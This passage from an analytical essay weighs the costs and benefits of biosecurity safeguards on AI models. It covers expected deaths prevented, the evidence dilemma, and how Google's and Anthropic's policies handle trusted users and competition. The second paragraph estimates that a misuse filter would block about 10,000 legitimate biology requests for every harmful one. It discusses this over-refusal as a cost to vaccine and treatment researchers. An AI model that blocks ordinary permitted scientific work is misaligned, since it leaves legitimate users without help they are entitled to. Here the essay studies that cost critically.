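The argument can hold even if the barrier probably has not fallen. Suppose a developer thinks there is only a 10 per cent chance that its model has reached Righetti's threshold, and that safeguards would remove half of the added risk. On Righetti's central estimate, the safeguards would prevent about 600 expected deaths a year, which he would value at around $5 billion. If the physical work is ten times harder than he assumes, those figures fall to about 60 deaths and $0.5 billion. That could still justify a cheap safeguard, but perhaps not one that slows down a large part of biology.

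The main objection is that unnecessary safeguards obstruct legitimate work. Nearly everyone who asks an AI system a difficult biology question is a student, a doctor or a scientist with an ordinary reason to ask. Suppose one request in a million is harmful, and a filter blocks 99 per cent of harmful requests and 1 per cent of legitimate ones. It would then block about 10,000 legitimate requests for every harmful one. Some of those would come from people working on vaccines or treatments, and delaying their work could also lead to deaths. This weakens the claim that unnecessary safeguards are easy to reverse, because removing a filter would not recover the time those people had already lost.

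Precaution can also become permanent when a developer has to rule out danger but its tests leave out physical work, because even very reassuring results may not be enough. Scores on written tests keep rising, so every new model will tend to count as having crossed the threshold, whatever novices can do in a laboratory. An announcement that a model has crossed it is therefore poor evidence that the physical barrier has fallen, since the company may only lack a test that could show the barrier still holds.

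The International AI Safety Report calls the general problem an "evidence dilemma": governments that act too early may commit to measures that don't work, but waiting may leave people exposed to harm. Google tries to deal with this through proportionality, weighing a safeguard's expected effect against its potential harm to innovation and considering how often people have attempted similar misuse. It is reasonable to consider the effect on innovation, but a record of few attempts offers little reassurance when even a sevenfold increase in risk could go unnoticed for a decade.

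Google also considers whether rival models offer the same abilities with weaker safeguards, in which case one more release adds little risk. Each company can make that argument truthfully, but if they all act on it, none has much reason to be the first to strengthen its safeguards. Anthropic cites a similar problem as the reason its policy now separates what it will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

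Anthropic reduces the burden on science mainly by exempting trusted users from its filters. A university virologist can then get help that an anonymous user cannot, which removes much of the burden for people at recognised institutions. Independent researchers and scientists at little-known institutions may find it harder to qualify. Vetting also works better against novices, the group most thresholds are designed around, than against a trained insider such as Bruce Ivins, who already had a government job and a laboratory.
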